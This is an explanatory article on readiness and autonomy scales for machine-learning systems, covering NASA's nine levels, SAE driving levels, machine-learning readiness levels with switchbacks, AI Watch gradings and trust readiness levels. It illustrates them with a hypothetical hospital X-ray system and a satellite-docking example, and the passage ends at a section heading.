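# Readiness scales for machine-learning systems: from supervised operation to full autonomy

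## What a readiness scale measures, and its three operating stages

A readiness scale is an ordered set of grades for how well a technology has been shown to work. Funders, buyers and regulators use these scales to decide whether a technology should go on to a harder test, a purchase or everyday service. For machine-learning systems, which get their behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, they also use the upper grades to decide how much work the system may do without a person watching. Near the top, the scale typically has three stages: supervised routine work, unsupervised work on a stated range of cases, and work with nobody on standby. People disagree about when a system should move up a grade. Some would go by the conditions under which engineers have tested it. Others would compare it with a human professional, or would first want to know how reliably it hands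 off to a person the cases it cannot handle.

Many of these scales descend from one that NASA, the US space agency, drew up for spacecraft.

### NASA's nine levels

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first technology readiness scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. It had seven levels, which NASA formally defined in 1989 and expanded to nine in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a white paper from NASA's Advanced Concepts Office, describes all nine with examples.

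| Level | What engineers have done by this point | An example from Mankins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | Measuring how a new fibre's strength changes with temperature |
| 2 | Thought of a practical application, still speculative | Proposing thin-film devices made from a new superconductor |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and laboratory experiment that the central idea works | Getting a slushy hydrogen propellant into the required state |
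| 4 | Made the basic parts work together in a laboratory | Running a flight-control method on a bench with simulated inputs |
| 5 | Tested the parts, with realistic supporting equipment, in simulated conditions | Putting a solar-array blanket in a vacuum chamber with artificial sunlight |
| 6 | Demonstrated a representative prototype in a relevant environment | Flying a small working model of a new radiator on the Space Shuttle |
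| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype at or near full scale in space | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
| 8 | Finished the actual system and qualified it by test | Loading and testing a new control algorithm on the Hubble telescope's computer |
| 9 | Run the actual system successfully on a mission | Using a new artificial-intelligence tool in live mission control |

Going down the table, the thing under test grows from a part to a whole system, and its surroundings get closer to the real ones. The required evidence changes too. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a table with exit criteria for each level, requires a peer-reviewed publication at level 1, documented test performance at levels 4 through 8, and documented mission results at level 9. The software column also separates testing from real use. By level 8 the team has thoroughly debugged the program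 and shown every function working in simulated scenarios. Level 9 requires that the program has run successfully in the real environment, with engineers in place to maintain it.

The scale requires real operation even after good tests because, for some technologies, no ground test reproduces the conditions that matter. Mankins's radiator sprays liquid droplets, and whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature acting together, so engineers have to fly it to find out. Faults also turn up after launch in systems that passed every earlier test. Mankins counts the repair of those faults, over the first 30 days or so, as part of level 9. *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit body, also defines level 9 as successful operation inside a product, in the environment the product was meant for.

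The scale is looser than its numbering suggests. Mankins notes that projects have often skipped the level 7 demonstration, which he would normally reserve for risky technology that a mission depends on. More importantly, level 9 sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of missions, so as worded, one successful mission could be enough. That may be tolerable for a spacecraft part, but it is much less tolerable for a program that will handle thousands of cases a week.

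A grade also applies to only one design. NASA's example is the space shuttle's fuel cells, which made its electricity and were at level 9. If an engineer proposed a major improvement, the improved version would start at level 1 while the old one stayed at 9.

### Readiness, autonomy and performance

Those fuel cells had the highest readiness grade but made no decisions. A readiness level grades the evidence so far that a technology works, while an autonomy level grades how a system and a person divide work and authority. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, written for a partnership of US space and defence agencies, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) remark that conversations about the maturity of autonomous spacecraft inevitably drift into levels of autonomy. They keep the two separate, using autonomy levels to assign roles to people and machines and readiness levels to describe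 how mature the machine is.

Some of the trouble comes from the word "autonomy," which has been defined in two ways. Hobbs and colleagues cite a NASA definition of it as the capacity to achieve goals independently of external control. Their own partnership defined it as decision-making authority that resides within the system. The second definition is more useful for grading, because people can grant authority and take it back. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help run computer services, uses the second definition and grades each system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. A diagnostic program that starts choosing its own queries has become more capable, but if it still cannot change anything in the running service, it has no more authority to act on that service than before.

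Capability of that kind belongs on yet another scale, one of performance levels, which grade how well a system does a task, often relative to people. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes a five-level scale for AI, ranging from abilities that machines mastered long ago to abilities fully equivalent to their human counterparts. A system's level doesn't show whether anyone has tried it in service or whether it may act alone.

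A high performance grade does not guarantee readiness. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve benchmark studies of AI agents that analyse satellite images and maps, with disaster response in mind. One of the benchmarks, GeoBenchX, mixes solvable tasks with tasks that have no answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the solvable tasks, at 0.55, but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, the lowest rate of any model tested. Another model, o4-mini, rejected 90%. The top scorer was therefore the most likely to give a rescue service a confident answer to a question the data could not settle. Newer models have since replaced both, and 0.55 is high only relative to the other scores in that table. No one had yet published a study of such an agent working on archived emergencies or alongside analysts during a live one. *Trust Before Autonomy* concludes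 that autonomy is a design choice and does not simply follow from capability.

### The driving levels, and the step from 3 to 4

The best-known autonomy scale is the one for cars in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The taxonomy uses the term "driving automation" and avoids "autonomous", partly because people use that word inconsistently.

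The six levels depend on who performs three tasks: steering and controlling the speed, watching the road and responding to it, and providing the fallback. SAE International uses "fallback" to mean taking over the driving or bringing the car to a safe stop when a part fails or the car is about to leave the conditions its designers planned for. Those conditions, such as the kind of road, weather, speed and time of day, make up the "operational design domain".

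| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
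| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

("Unlimited" means wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive. A Level 5 car may still pull over in a white-out.)

Only the fallback column changes between Levels 3 and 4. With a Level 3 feature that drives in motorway traffic jams, the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must take over when the car requests it. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can notice without watching it. If the car reaches a crash scene it cannot get through, it issues a request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes the wheel. Safety at Level 3 therefore depends on that person being awake, qualified and quick enough.

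At Level 4, nobody has to respond. If the motorway ends while the passenger is asleep, the car must reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. Some Level 3 cars can do this in favourable conditions, such as beside a clear shoulder, but they are not Level 4 because they cannot do it reliably in all the conditions they drive in.

SAE International allows a safe stop, or "minimal risk condition", to be simply a stop in the car's current path. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an argument that this leaves a gap in the definition. If any stop the system can manage counts, then every car that reliably stops somewhere is Level 4, and no car is Level 3. The proposed fix is to distinguish the stop a system can attain, given its own faults, from the stop people should expect, given only the road and the rest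 of the vehicle. When a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be the best any driver could do, so it meets both descriptions. When a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the system can no longer find the shoulder, stopping in the lane is all it can attain, but the automation has still failed because there was a shoulder and the car could have rolled onto it. On this reading, a Level 4 label means that the system will reliably reach the expected stop. This is one proposal for amending the definition, and it does seem to be needed, because unless somebody defines a safe stop beforehand, a system can qualify by stopping wherever it is able to.

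The driving levels also include the reverse of the fuel-cell case, a system with a high autonomy level but only the readiness of a prototype. SAE International describes its levels as "assigned, rather than measured". They express what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and no set of tests could conclusively verify one. A prototype that its makers intend for Level 4 is therefore already Level 4, even while a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to take over.

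A system can be highly autonomous without being highly skilled. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has a much harder task. SAE International therefore warns against reading Level 4 as "better" than Level 3.

### Three operating stages

For machine-learning systems in general, three stages cover the upper end of most readiness scales. The stages differ in what the person still has to do.

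In *supervised steady operation*, the system does routine work continuously while a person watches the whole time and can step in.

In *bounded autonomy*, the system works unsupervised within a stated operating domain, the conditions and kinds of input for which somebody has approved it, and passes other cases to a person. This is called escalation, and deciding when to do it is a separate problem. The person no longer watches the system and handles only the cases it escalates. A Level 3 car needs a person to respond within seconds, while a Level 4 car that encounters a strange object in its lane can stop and wait for a remote assistant to check its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell it to drive on.

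In *full autonomy*, the system works with no person available to take over. People still install it, maintain it and read its records, but they cannot intervene in a case in progress. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly defines full autonomy as the system achieving its expected function without any human intervention. "Full" here means that nobody can take over, not that the system can operate in all conditions. An airport shuttle that nobody can take over is fully autonomous even if it runs only on one fixed track, whereas SAE International reserves the word "full" for Level 5, which is not limited to specific operating conditions.

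No published scale appears to contain exactly this sequence, which is best taken as a summary of the upper stages of several scales. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, has the closest wording. The top three of its five levels are "approved autonomy", "bounded autonomy" and "full autonomy", but the definitions match less closely than the names. At the approved level, a person authorises every action. At the bounded level, the machine acts alone on reversible, low-stakes matters that people authorised in advance, and somebody can still veto or halt it in real time. This level is closer to supervised steady operation as defined above. The scale also measures only autonomy, and is meant for setting the most authority a machine may have over each class of action.

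The protocol closest in purpose is the one Angelidis and colleagues propose for satellite-image agents. An agent starts on benchmarks, then replays archived emergencies, then runs in the background during live ones without any of its output being released. In the fourth stage, which is supervised, its maps go through the emergency service's ordinary quality control. The fifth and last stage is conditional. To move up a stage, an agent must pass a gate, which specifies the evidence and approval it needs. An agent that fails is demoted to a lower stage. The protocol stops short of full autonomy, since the last stage covers only low-consequence sub-tasks under continuous monitoring, and the agent loses those at any sign of drift.

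The three stages combine features of both kinds of scale. Their names describe authority, as autonomy levels do, but moving from one stage to the next requires evidence, as it does with readiness levels. An organisation can grant the authority in an afternoon by changing a setting, but it can't set in advance how long gathering the evidence will take.

### An example: chest X-rays at one hospital

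In an invented example, a system reads chest X-rays at a hospital and writes the report that a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, would otherwise write. Its operating domain is adult patients imaged at that hospital on either of two scanner types, Type A and Type B.

A child's X-ray falls outside the domain, as does an adult's X-ray from a portable machine of a third type, or one sent by another hospital for a second opinion. The system might well report all of these correctly, but people have approved it only for use within the domain. Machine-learning versions of the NASA scale treat claims similarly. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), which merges three earlier frameworks into one, gives a system a lower grade when its makers claim more than their evidence covers. For example, "It reads chest X-rays" is a much broader claim than "it reads adult chest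 X-rays from these two scanners in this building".

Under supervised steady operation, the system drafts every report, and a radiologist checks the drafts as they come in and can correct or stop any of them before they reach the ward. Under bounded autonomy, reports on adults from the two scanners go straight to the treating doctor. The child's X-ray and any adult image the system flags as doubtful go to the radiologist.

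Under full autonomy, the system has no radiologist to send the child's X-ray to, so it can only withhold a report and mark the image as unread. That is probably safe for a routine check before a planned operation, but it is dangerous for a child in the emergency department with a collapsed lung, because it could delay urgent treatment.

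## Setting the level by where the system has been tested

Before the hospital chooses one of these stages for its X-ray system, it has to decide how far to trust it. The oldest approach, which NASA's nine levels follow, is to judge a system by the most realistic setting in which it has worked: first a laboratory, then a realistic trial, then live operation.

There is a good argument for setting the level of machine-learning systems this way. Engineers can calculate from physics roughly how a radiator should behave in orbit, but they can't do that for a learned model, which picks up whatever patterns predict the right answer in its training data, including patterns that hold only there. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) mentions the mistaken conclusion, drawn from correlations in patient data, that asthma lowers the risk of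 dying of pneumonia. (The usual explanation is that doctors treated asthmatic patients more intensively, so fewer of them died.) A laboratory test would not expose the mistake if the test cases came from the same records. The mistake might be discovered only once doctors used the model to decide whom to treat.

Medical research gives other reasons to distrust laboratory results. Lavin and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19. The reviewers found that none of the models was fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

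A live setting also tests everything around the model. For example, data suppliers change their file formats without warning, and a model can be too expensive to run. Netflix never fully deployed the program that won its $1 million prize because the engineering would have cost too much, which accuracy scores don't measure. An outsider, such as a buyer, can also find out fairly easily where a system has run, and for how long, without understanding the model or agreeing with its maker about what counts as good performance.

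### Ten levels for machine learning

Lavin and colleagues, who have worked on both spacecraft and machine learning, considered NASA's full process excessive for most software. They wrote a leaner version, the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, numbered 0 to 9.

| Level | Work | Data | Review | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Read the literature and work out the mathematics | None required, but a plan for getting some | The head of the laboratory checks that the idea is sound | A "level card", opened with the hypotheses and research plan |
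| 1. Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on particular properties of the model | A sample, real or synthetic | Fellow researchers check the science | Results and version numbers, added to the card |
| 2. Proof of principle | Run the model in simulated conditions | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Reviewers check that the research claims hold and that others can reproduce them | Research requirements, each with a way to check it |
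| 3. System development | Turn rough code into a sound prototype | Much the same, with some set aside for testing | Engineers join and check the software | Documentation of the code and its tests |
| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstrate the technology in a real application | Real and representative data | A mixed panel checks usefulness, data quality, security and privacy | Requirements with risks quantified |
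| 5. Capability | Make the model part of a larger process and hand it to a product team | Much the same, prepared for more users | Reviewers confirm that the team has finished all the research checks | Draft product requirements |
| 6. Application development | Rewrite the code to product standard | Extra data from other sources, and deliberately altered examples | Reviewers check code quality, ethics and compliance with the law | Full product requirements, including where the system will run |
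| 7. Integration | Fit the system into existing software | A fixed "golden" dataset for comparing versions | Reviewers check the data pipelines and test suites | Risk table and test scorecard |
| 8. Mission-ready | Show that the final system works under expected conditions | Live data, with automatic logging in place | Everyone with a stake checks every requirement and decides whether to deploy | Evidence for each requirement |
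| 9. Deployment | Run, monitor and maintain the system | Logged inputs and outputs | Owners repeat the review at regular intervals | Monitoring reports |

Up to level 3, a team can work entirely with public or simulated data. At level 4 it has to use real data from the intended application, even if it has good methods for checking that its synthetic data looks realistic. Code standards also rise with the levels. At level 1, Lavin and colleagues accept messy code and discourage testing all of it, because the aim is to run many experiments quickly.

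Many projects get into trouble around level 5. Some stall because managers struggle to find the people and money to turn research into a product. Others skip the level. According to Lavin and colleagues, companies usually take a model that somebody else has trained, adjust it on their own data and deploy it without doing the work of levels 5 to 7.

The skipped levels contain most of the tests for faults that an ordinary accuracy score misses. One is metamorphic testing, in which engineers change an input in a known way and check that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For instance, slightly brightening a chest X-ray should not change the system's report, and engineers can check this without knowing the correct diagnosis.

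At level 8 the team may run the system in "shadow mode", in which it processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. This shows how well the whole system handles real incoming data.

Every level ends with a review. The panel either passes the technology or lists the tasks that remain, and it goes through an ethics checklist each time. To help set priorities, the team gives each requirement a risk score:

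risk = p(failure) × value

Here p(failure) is the probability that the component fails, and value is a whole number from 1 to 10 that rates how much the component matters. Suppose the part of the X-ray system that matches images to patients has a 2% chance of failing and a value of 10, so its risk is 0.2. The part that formats the reports has a 5% chance of failing but a value of only 2, so its risk is 0.1. The team should work on the matching first, even though it is less likely to fail.

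The level card (a "TRL Card" in the original) keeps all this information in one place as the project changes hands. It names the owners and reviewers and gives the current versions of the code, model and data. It also records things that developers often know but don't write down, such as the model's assumptions, the biases in its data and the unusual cases that cause problems. Google had already proposed "model cards" for people outside the development team. Level cards are denser, more like the datasheets that come with medical devices.

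A system has the same level as its least ready part. If the X-ray model is at level 8 but the program that sends its reports to the ward is at level 6, the system is at level 6. This rule stops a team from presenting one impressive component as a finished product.

The level of a system's lowest-rated part is best treated as an upper limit on the level of the whole system, because it doesn't guarantee that the parts will work together. Lavin and colleagues describe a phone app for recognising and sorting rubbish, which its developers built largely from existing components. Many of the difficulties came from combining parts that teams had developed and validated separately. The scale allows for this by giving a combination of parts a level of its own.

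### Switchbacks

Projects can also move down the scale, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". The component loses its level and has to meet the requirements and pass the reviews again to regain it, so a switchback involves more than retraining a model on extra data.

Switchbacks, which return a technology to a lower level, fall into three kinds according to what triggers them. In a discovery switchback, engineers find a technical gap. For example, a vision program might turn out to work only with a class of camera that the final product may not have. It then drops from level 6 to level 3, and the team has to prove the concept again with a cheaper camera. In a review switchback, the panel sends a component back, often for business reasons such as a change in funding. An embedded switchback is part of the process from the start. One returns a technology from level 4 to level 2 for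 more basic research, and another applies to systems already in use.

Lavin and colleagues are inconsistent about how far back a system in use should go. In their description of level 9, any changed component returns to level 7 or earlier, but in their methods section the switchback is from level 9 to level 4. A team might only have to repeat its integration tests under the first rule, but would have to prove the concept again under the second.

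They also warn against returning to a level the team never completed. Most projects start partway up the scale. For example, a company using a ready-made object-recognition model might begin at level 3. If it later finds a basic flaw in the model, it has no level 2 work to go back to and may not employ anyone who could do that work.

### A meteor detector, from level 1 to level 9

One case study follows a system nearly to the top of the readiness scale. In 2010 NASA established Cameras for Allsky Meteor Surveillance, which uses hundreds of off-the-shelf security cameras to record the night sky. At first, scientists collected the hard disks, worked out the path of each streak of light by hand and decided whether it was a meteor or something else, such as a plane or bird. In 2017 a team at the Frontier Development Lab, a research programme that applies AI to NASA's problems, set out to automate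 the work.

At level 1, the team studied the cameras' recordings, which showed meteors but also satellites, clouds, the tail lights of planes and the eyes of cats looking into the lens. Knowing how these differed from meteors helped the team design the model. It also helped with the imbalance in the data, which the team tried to deal with from the start.

At levels 2 and 3, the team built a rough version of the whole process, from camera to prediction, and then improved the parts. At level 4, it trained its first serious models on difficult real data. The reviewers included astronomers and product managers as well as machine-learning researchers, and they pressed the team to compare its results with existing methods and to fix remaining problems with the imbalance. Lavin and colleagues think the team would probably have overlooked these points without those reviewers.

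For level 5, the team made a website where anyone could look at the previous night's meteors and check the model's predictions. Feedback came in almost daily. At level 6, this feedback led to a new way of generating varied training examples, which improved the model, and to features visitors wanted, such as constellations for reference. A group of citizen scientists built the second version of the site.

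Level 7 was hard because the camera network was years older than the model and belonged to several organisations. The team also had to integrate code from outside volunteers, which it checked with a test scorecard and a list of metamorphic tests.

The team had a small set of labelled recordings and a much larger unlabelled set, so it tried a technique called active learning to use the unlabelled ones. An early version worked through a decade of these recordings and scored slightly better on the deployment tests. The team still made a switchback, returning the feature from level 8 to level 7 for the next release so that it would not hold up the rest of the system.

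At level 9, the team watches for changes in weather, smoke and cloud that affect the view. Some problems are local, as in Australia and New Zealand, where the system has mistaken fireflies and other insects for meteors. The system can send a detection to a scientist when the model has low confidence in it.

The camera network has since grown sixfold, and the project has discovered ten new meteor showers. This shows that a team can follow the process and build a useful system. It is weaker evidence that the process caused the success, because the people describing the benefits also designed the levels, and they don't compare the project with a similar one that didn't use the levels. They also don't report how often the finished detector, which reached level 9, is wrong.

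### How AI Watch graded whole technologies

People can also grade a technology in general by where it has been tested. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) did this for the European Commission in *AI Watch*, using a lightly adapted version of NASA's nine levels, in which only levels 7 to 9 involve the real environment.

They chose technologies from seven areas of AI, such as perception and robotics, and estimated each one's level from research papers and products on the market. A panel of specialists then made its own estimates using the same scoring guide. The authors gave a range where the evidence was patchy or people disagreed. The exercise was fairly informal, and they acknowledge that a larger panel, with more training and a systematic way of reaching consensus, would have given more reliable results. One of the nine authors is also listed as a panellist.

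The grade reflects the work of the best research team or company as of 2020, not the average one. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues justify this by arguing that others quickly copy digital technology. That makes sense for forecasting what will soon be available, but the particular product a buyer is considering may not have reached that level.

A single grade for a technology meant very little, because a category such as "cleaning robots" included machines at very different levels. Robots that vacuum floors were at level 9, because people all over the world had them at home. Robots that tidy objects or fold laundry were at level 3, and a robot that could do housework in general was at level 1. Each technology therefore got its own chart, with readiness on the vertical axis and generality, the range of tasks and conditions it can handle, on the horizontal axis.

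The line on these charts usually falls from left to right, because narrow versions of a technology become ready first. A steep drop suggests that the next step needs new basic research, while a flatter line suggests that researchers already have the main ideas. The shape also depends on how finely the horizontal axis is divided, and there was no standard scale of generality across technologies.

The charts also show how easily a team with a system stuck at level 7 can claim level 9 by narrowing what the system is supposed to do. This can be sensible, as it was with vacuum cleaners. But Martínez-Plumed and colleagues worry that funders who demand a high readiness level encourage researchers to solve a simplified problem whose solution works nowhere else.

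Some of the 2022 placements are now mainly of historical interest. Those for self-driving cars used SAE International's driving levels to measure generality. Driver assistance, at driving Levels 1 and 2, was placed at readiness level 9. Driving Level 4, at which nobody has to take over, was placed between readiness levels 4 and 7, most often at 5. That seems low even for the time. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, had been carrying passengers in suburbs of Phoenix without a driver since late 2020, and by the best-performer rule this should arguably have counted as readiness level 9 within a small area. Driverless taxis have since spread to several other American cities.

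The paper also grades large models trained on text, images and other kinds of data. It puts tasks involving several kinds of data at levels 3 to 5, and reasoning and common sense at levels 1 to 3. These grades are out of date too. Assistants that handle text, images and speech together are now everyday products, and companies use these models for programming and other work that requires reasoning.

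Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered tying readiness levels to benchmark scores, which would have relied less on opinion. They noted that a score could overstate readiness if the errors cluster in one kind of input. For example, if a face-recognition system scores 70% and most of its errors are on noisy pictures, it has shown only the narrower ability to recognize faces in clear pictures. They suggest requiring a much higher score, such as 99%, before a benchmark counts as evidence of readiness.

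### The X-ray system, level by level

The hospital's X-ray system can serve as an illustration of how a team might apply the ten levels.

At level 2, the developers test the model on public collections of chest images. A good result shows that the method can find disease in the kind of images researchers publish. It is only weak evidence that the model will work at this hospital, because the images came from other scanners and other patients.

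At level 4, the developers run the model on the hospital's own archive of adult images from scanner Types A and B, and compare its reports with those radiologists wrote at the time. Over the next three levels, they connect the model to the hospital's software and test the connections. They would check, for instance, that a child's X-ray always goes to a radiologist.

At level 8, the system runs silently. It writes a report on every eligible image, but the ward never sees these reports, and radiologists work as usual. The developers later compare the system's reports with the radiologists'. The comparison reveals problems that did not show up in the tidy archive, such as images that arrive sideways or a portable scanner that labels its pictures "Type A".

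At level 9, the system drafts reports in daily use and a radiologist checks each one. The hospital also monitors for drift, a change in the data after deployment. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because the hospital opens an outpatient clinic and more of its patients have healthy lungs. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, for example because new guidelines call for reporting small spots radiologists used to ignore.

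The hospital often won't know whether a draft was right until a later scan or biopsy. Lavin and colleagues recommend recording all outputs so that the team can score them when those results arrive.

The hospital should score the drafts as the system wrote them, before any correction. Otherwise, corrections could keep the reports that reach the ward excellent while the drafts get steadily worse. In the rubbish-sorting app, the user's input comes after the first vision model and can also hide a slight decline in it, until an unusual picture makes the whole app fail.

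For the same reason, reaching level 9 does not show that a system is ready for bounded autonomy. Level 9 means that the system worked in its real setting, which can include people who check its output. A system can reach level 9 through years of use in which a radiologist caught its mistakes, and the meteor detector reached it while scientists were still available to check doubtful cases.

### Conditions that never came up

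Even in the real setting, a live trial tests a system only under the circumstances that arise during the trial. If the hospital runs its silent trial from April to September, the trial will include little of the winter flu season and may include no cases of some rare but dangerous medical conditions.

Lavin and colleagues themselves give two examples of this. The meteor detector had trouble with fireflies only in certain places. When they moved a system that spots defects in metal surfaces from one site to another, the data changed enough to upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects.

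Using a system can also change the cases it receives. In a project on brain-tissue slides, Lavin and colleagues worried that pathologists would start choosing the slides they found hardest, so the model would receive a different mix from the one in its trial. They call this a hidden feedback loop, and they brought in medical experts early to help design tests for it.

In general, they treat live running as only part of the evidence. A team should test critical scenarios one by one before deployment, and it can generate synthetic examples of events too rare to collect. It should keep monitoring the system after deployment. They accept that nobody can anticipate every problem with real data, and they compare their levels to a pilot's checklist, not an autopilot.

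This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because people can write tests only for events they have thought of, and monitoring may catch a new kind of failure only after it has affected a patient. As a further remedy, based on the generality axis in the AI Watch charts, assessors could state the conditions along with the grade. "Level 9 for adults on scanner Types A and B, April to September" is less impressive than "level 9", but the hospital can see from it what it still has to find out. How many cases a trial needs is a separate statistical question.

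### When the model changes

The other difficulty is that trial evidence applies only to the version tested, as it did with NASA's fuel cells. Spacecraft parts change slowly enough for engineers to repeat the trials for each new design, but developers may want to update a model every month.

A small update to a machine-learning system can have wide effects because the system's parts depend on one another in ways that engineers can't easily separate. Lavin and colleagues quote a principle from earlier work on machine-learning software, "changing anything changes everything". For example, adding a feature to improve a model can slow it down or introduce a bias.

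Under the embedded switchback, any change to a component of a deployed system sends the system back to level 7 or earlier, and the new version must qualify for deployment again. Much of this can be quick, because the team can run its automated tests and golden dataset on every new version.

Live running is the slow part. If the hospital wants three months of silent operation before each release, it cannot also update the system monthly. It could update less often or accept a shorter trial for minor changes, but then somebody has to decide which changes are minor, and Lavin and colleagues offer no test for that. They also don't say outright whether ordinary retraining counts as a change, although on a plain reading of the rule, a retrained model is a changed component.

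Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also say that level 9 need not be permanent. If wide use reveals a flaw or a safety problem, people may have to withdraw the system and reconsider its level. This applies once somebody notices a fault, but an update can undermine the evidence for the system's level before anything visibly goes wrong.

The hospital may not control when its X-ray model changes, because a supplier that runs the model on its own computers could replace it overnight. The level card lists the version the hospital approved, so staff can spot the change, but only if the supplier tells them which version is running.

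## Requiring trust, people and data to be ready as well

Even if the hospital knows which version of the X-ray system it is running and has tested that version on live images, it can have problems that have little to do with the software. Radiologists might approve draft reports without reading them properly, or distrust the drafts so much that they rewrite every report. The supplier might have had no right to train the model on the patient images it used. A readiness level based only on where the system has worked would not show any of these problems.

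Johns Hopkins APL (2022), an American research laboratory, argues that a technology can be ready to deploy without being ready to work well alongside the person who uses it. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a guide to getting military prototypes into service, lists troops' training and buy-in among the "ditches of death" where projects get stuck. Data can cause similar problems. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that NASA's levels do not explicitly account for the quality of a system's data.

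Lavin and colleagues already have their reviewers check data, privacy and ethics at various levels, so the disagreement is mostly about how these factors should affect the grade buyers see. Some people would give trust its own scale, while others would let a weakness in the data or staff training limit the overall grade.

### A separate scale for trust

Hobbs and colleagues grade autonomous spacecraft on two nine-level scales, one for readiness and one for trust. They intend the pair, called the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, to supplement NASA's levels. They added the trust scale because autonomy gives a machine authority that a person used to have. NASA's levels assume a human controller, who brings values and a wider understanding of the mission that software doesn't automatically have when it takes control.

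Trust here means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the system, while trustworthiness means the system's actual competence, given its authority and the consequences of what it might do.

| Level | Readiness of the autonomy | Trust in the autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody has identified a use for it, but no code exists | The designer finds the planned performance acceptable |
| 2 | Researchers run simulations with simplified models or clean data | The designer understands how it performs |
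| 3 | Early prototype software performs the core functions in rough simulations | A tester finds its performance acceptable and understandable |
| 4 | Prototype software runs in enough simulated scenarios to show how reliable and safe it is | The tester's judgement holds across varied conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
| 5 | Complete prototypes run in real time on highly realistic inputs | An operator finds its performance acceptable and understandable in simulation |
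| 6 | Flight-standard code passes its qualification tests on suitable hardware | An operator does so in a relevant environment |
| 7 | The team demonstrates it on a prototype in space, or somewhere very similar | An operator does so in the operational environment |
| 8 | The finished autonomy has passed every formal test, including stress tests | The operator's judgement holds across varied conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
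| 9 | It has worked on missions for several programmes, and staff monitor it continuously | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it across varied conditions |

Each readiness level has requirements of four kinds: evidence that the autonomy behaves correctly, its fit with its surroundings, the state of the code, and how it works with operators. A team therefore can't advance on good code alone. (The code requirement at level 7 repeats the one at level 3 word for word. This is presumably a slip, because the code has already met flight standards by level 6.)

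The trust scale requires operators to see the system in conditions that cause errors. Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which people first assumed that automation was perfect, then quickly lost trust when it made a mistake. In a study of pilots, one said that a single error would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

The trust level is most useful when compared with the readiness level. When trust is higher than readiness, people are likely to become overconfident and rely on the system for things it does badly. They may also leave a reliable system unused if readiness is higher than trust, which creates extra work. A high trust level is not necessarily good, because it means that people accept the system and believe they understand it, and they could be wrong.

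The top trust level also seems too strict, since it requires universal acceptance, so one stubborn operator could keep a system from reaching it. Hobbs and colleagues present their definitions as a starting point and ask anyone who tries them to report the results, whether or not they succeed.

### Docking two satellites

To illustrate the scales, Hobbs and colleagues imagine a company that wants a "chaser" spacecraft to dock autonomously with a satellite. The chaser is controlled by a neural network that learned by trial and error in simulation.

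At readiness level 1, the company has a concept and has considered the risks. It expects the network to suggest actions for operators to choose from. At level 2, researchers train the network on a spacecraft simplified to a single point with mass, and decide to measure success by fuel and time. By level 3, the simulated spacecraft can also rotate. The team realises that it needs a separate safety program to keep the network within bounds, because nobody can fully inspect how the network reaches its decisions. At level 4, the simulation includes contact forces, and operators who watch it explain what data they would need before they believed an approach was safe.

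At level 5 the company moves to a stand-in spacecraft on the ground, with a display that shows operators the network's reasons and safety limits. At level 6 it installs everything on the actual hardware and tests it with both normal and abnormal inputs. The chaser flies at level 7, but its target exists only in a computer on the ground, so the two cannot collide. Level 8 uses two real spacecraft. Before each phase of the approach, the chaser submits its planned actions to operators for approval. After a successful docking, operators back the chaser away and repeat the exercise from other angles and in different light. The system reaches level 9 once it has flown successful missions for several programmes.

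The designer is satisfied with the system's simulated performance by trust level 2, and a tester is satisfied across several conditions by level 4. Operators accept the system on the ground stand-in at level 5, on the flight hardware at level 6, and for a fixed set of tasks in orbit at level 7. By level 8 an operator accepts it from many starting positions and for other jobs, such as inspection, and at level 9 operators ask to use it.

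Both scales rise smoothly in this story, but a mismatch between them could easily occur at readiness level 8. If controllers trusted the chaser too much, they might approve every plan without checking it, and the trials would then provide little evidence about whether the plans were good. If they trusted it too little, they might refuse sound plans, and the chaser would never build up the record it needs for level 9.

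NASA has built trust in a similar way with AEGIS, software that chooses scientific targets for Mars rovers. Operators let it plan more and more of an observation before letting it carry one out. NASA first sent the software to Opportunity in 2009, almost six years after the rover landed, when the main mission was over and the team could accept more risk. A later rover, Curiosity, has used it routinely since 2016.

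### Five conditions for military systems

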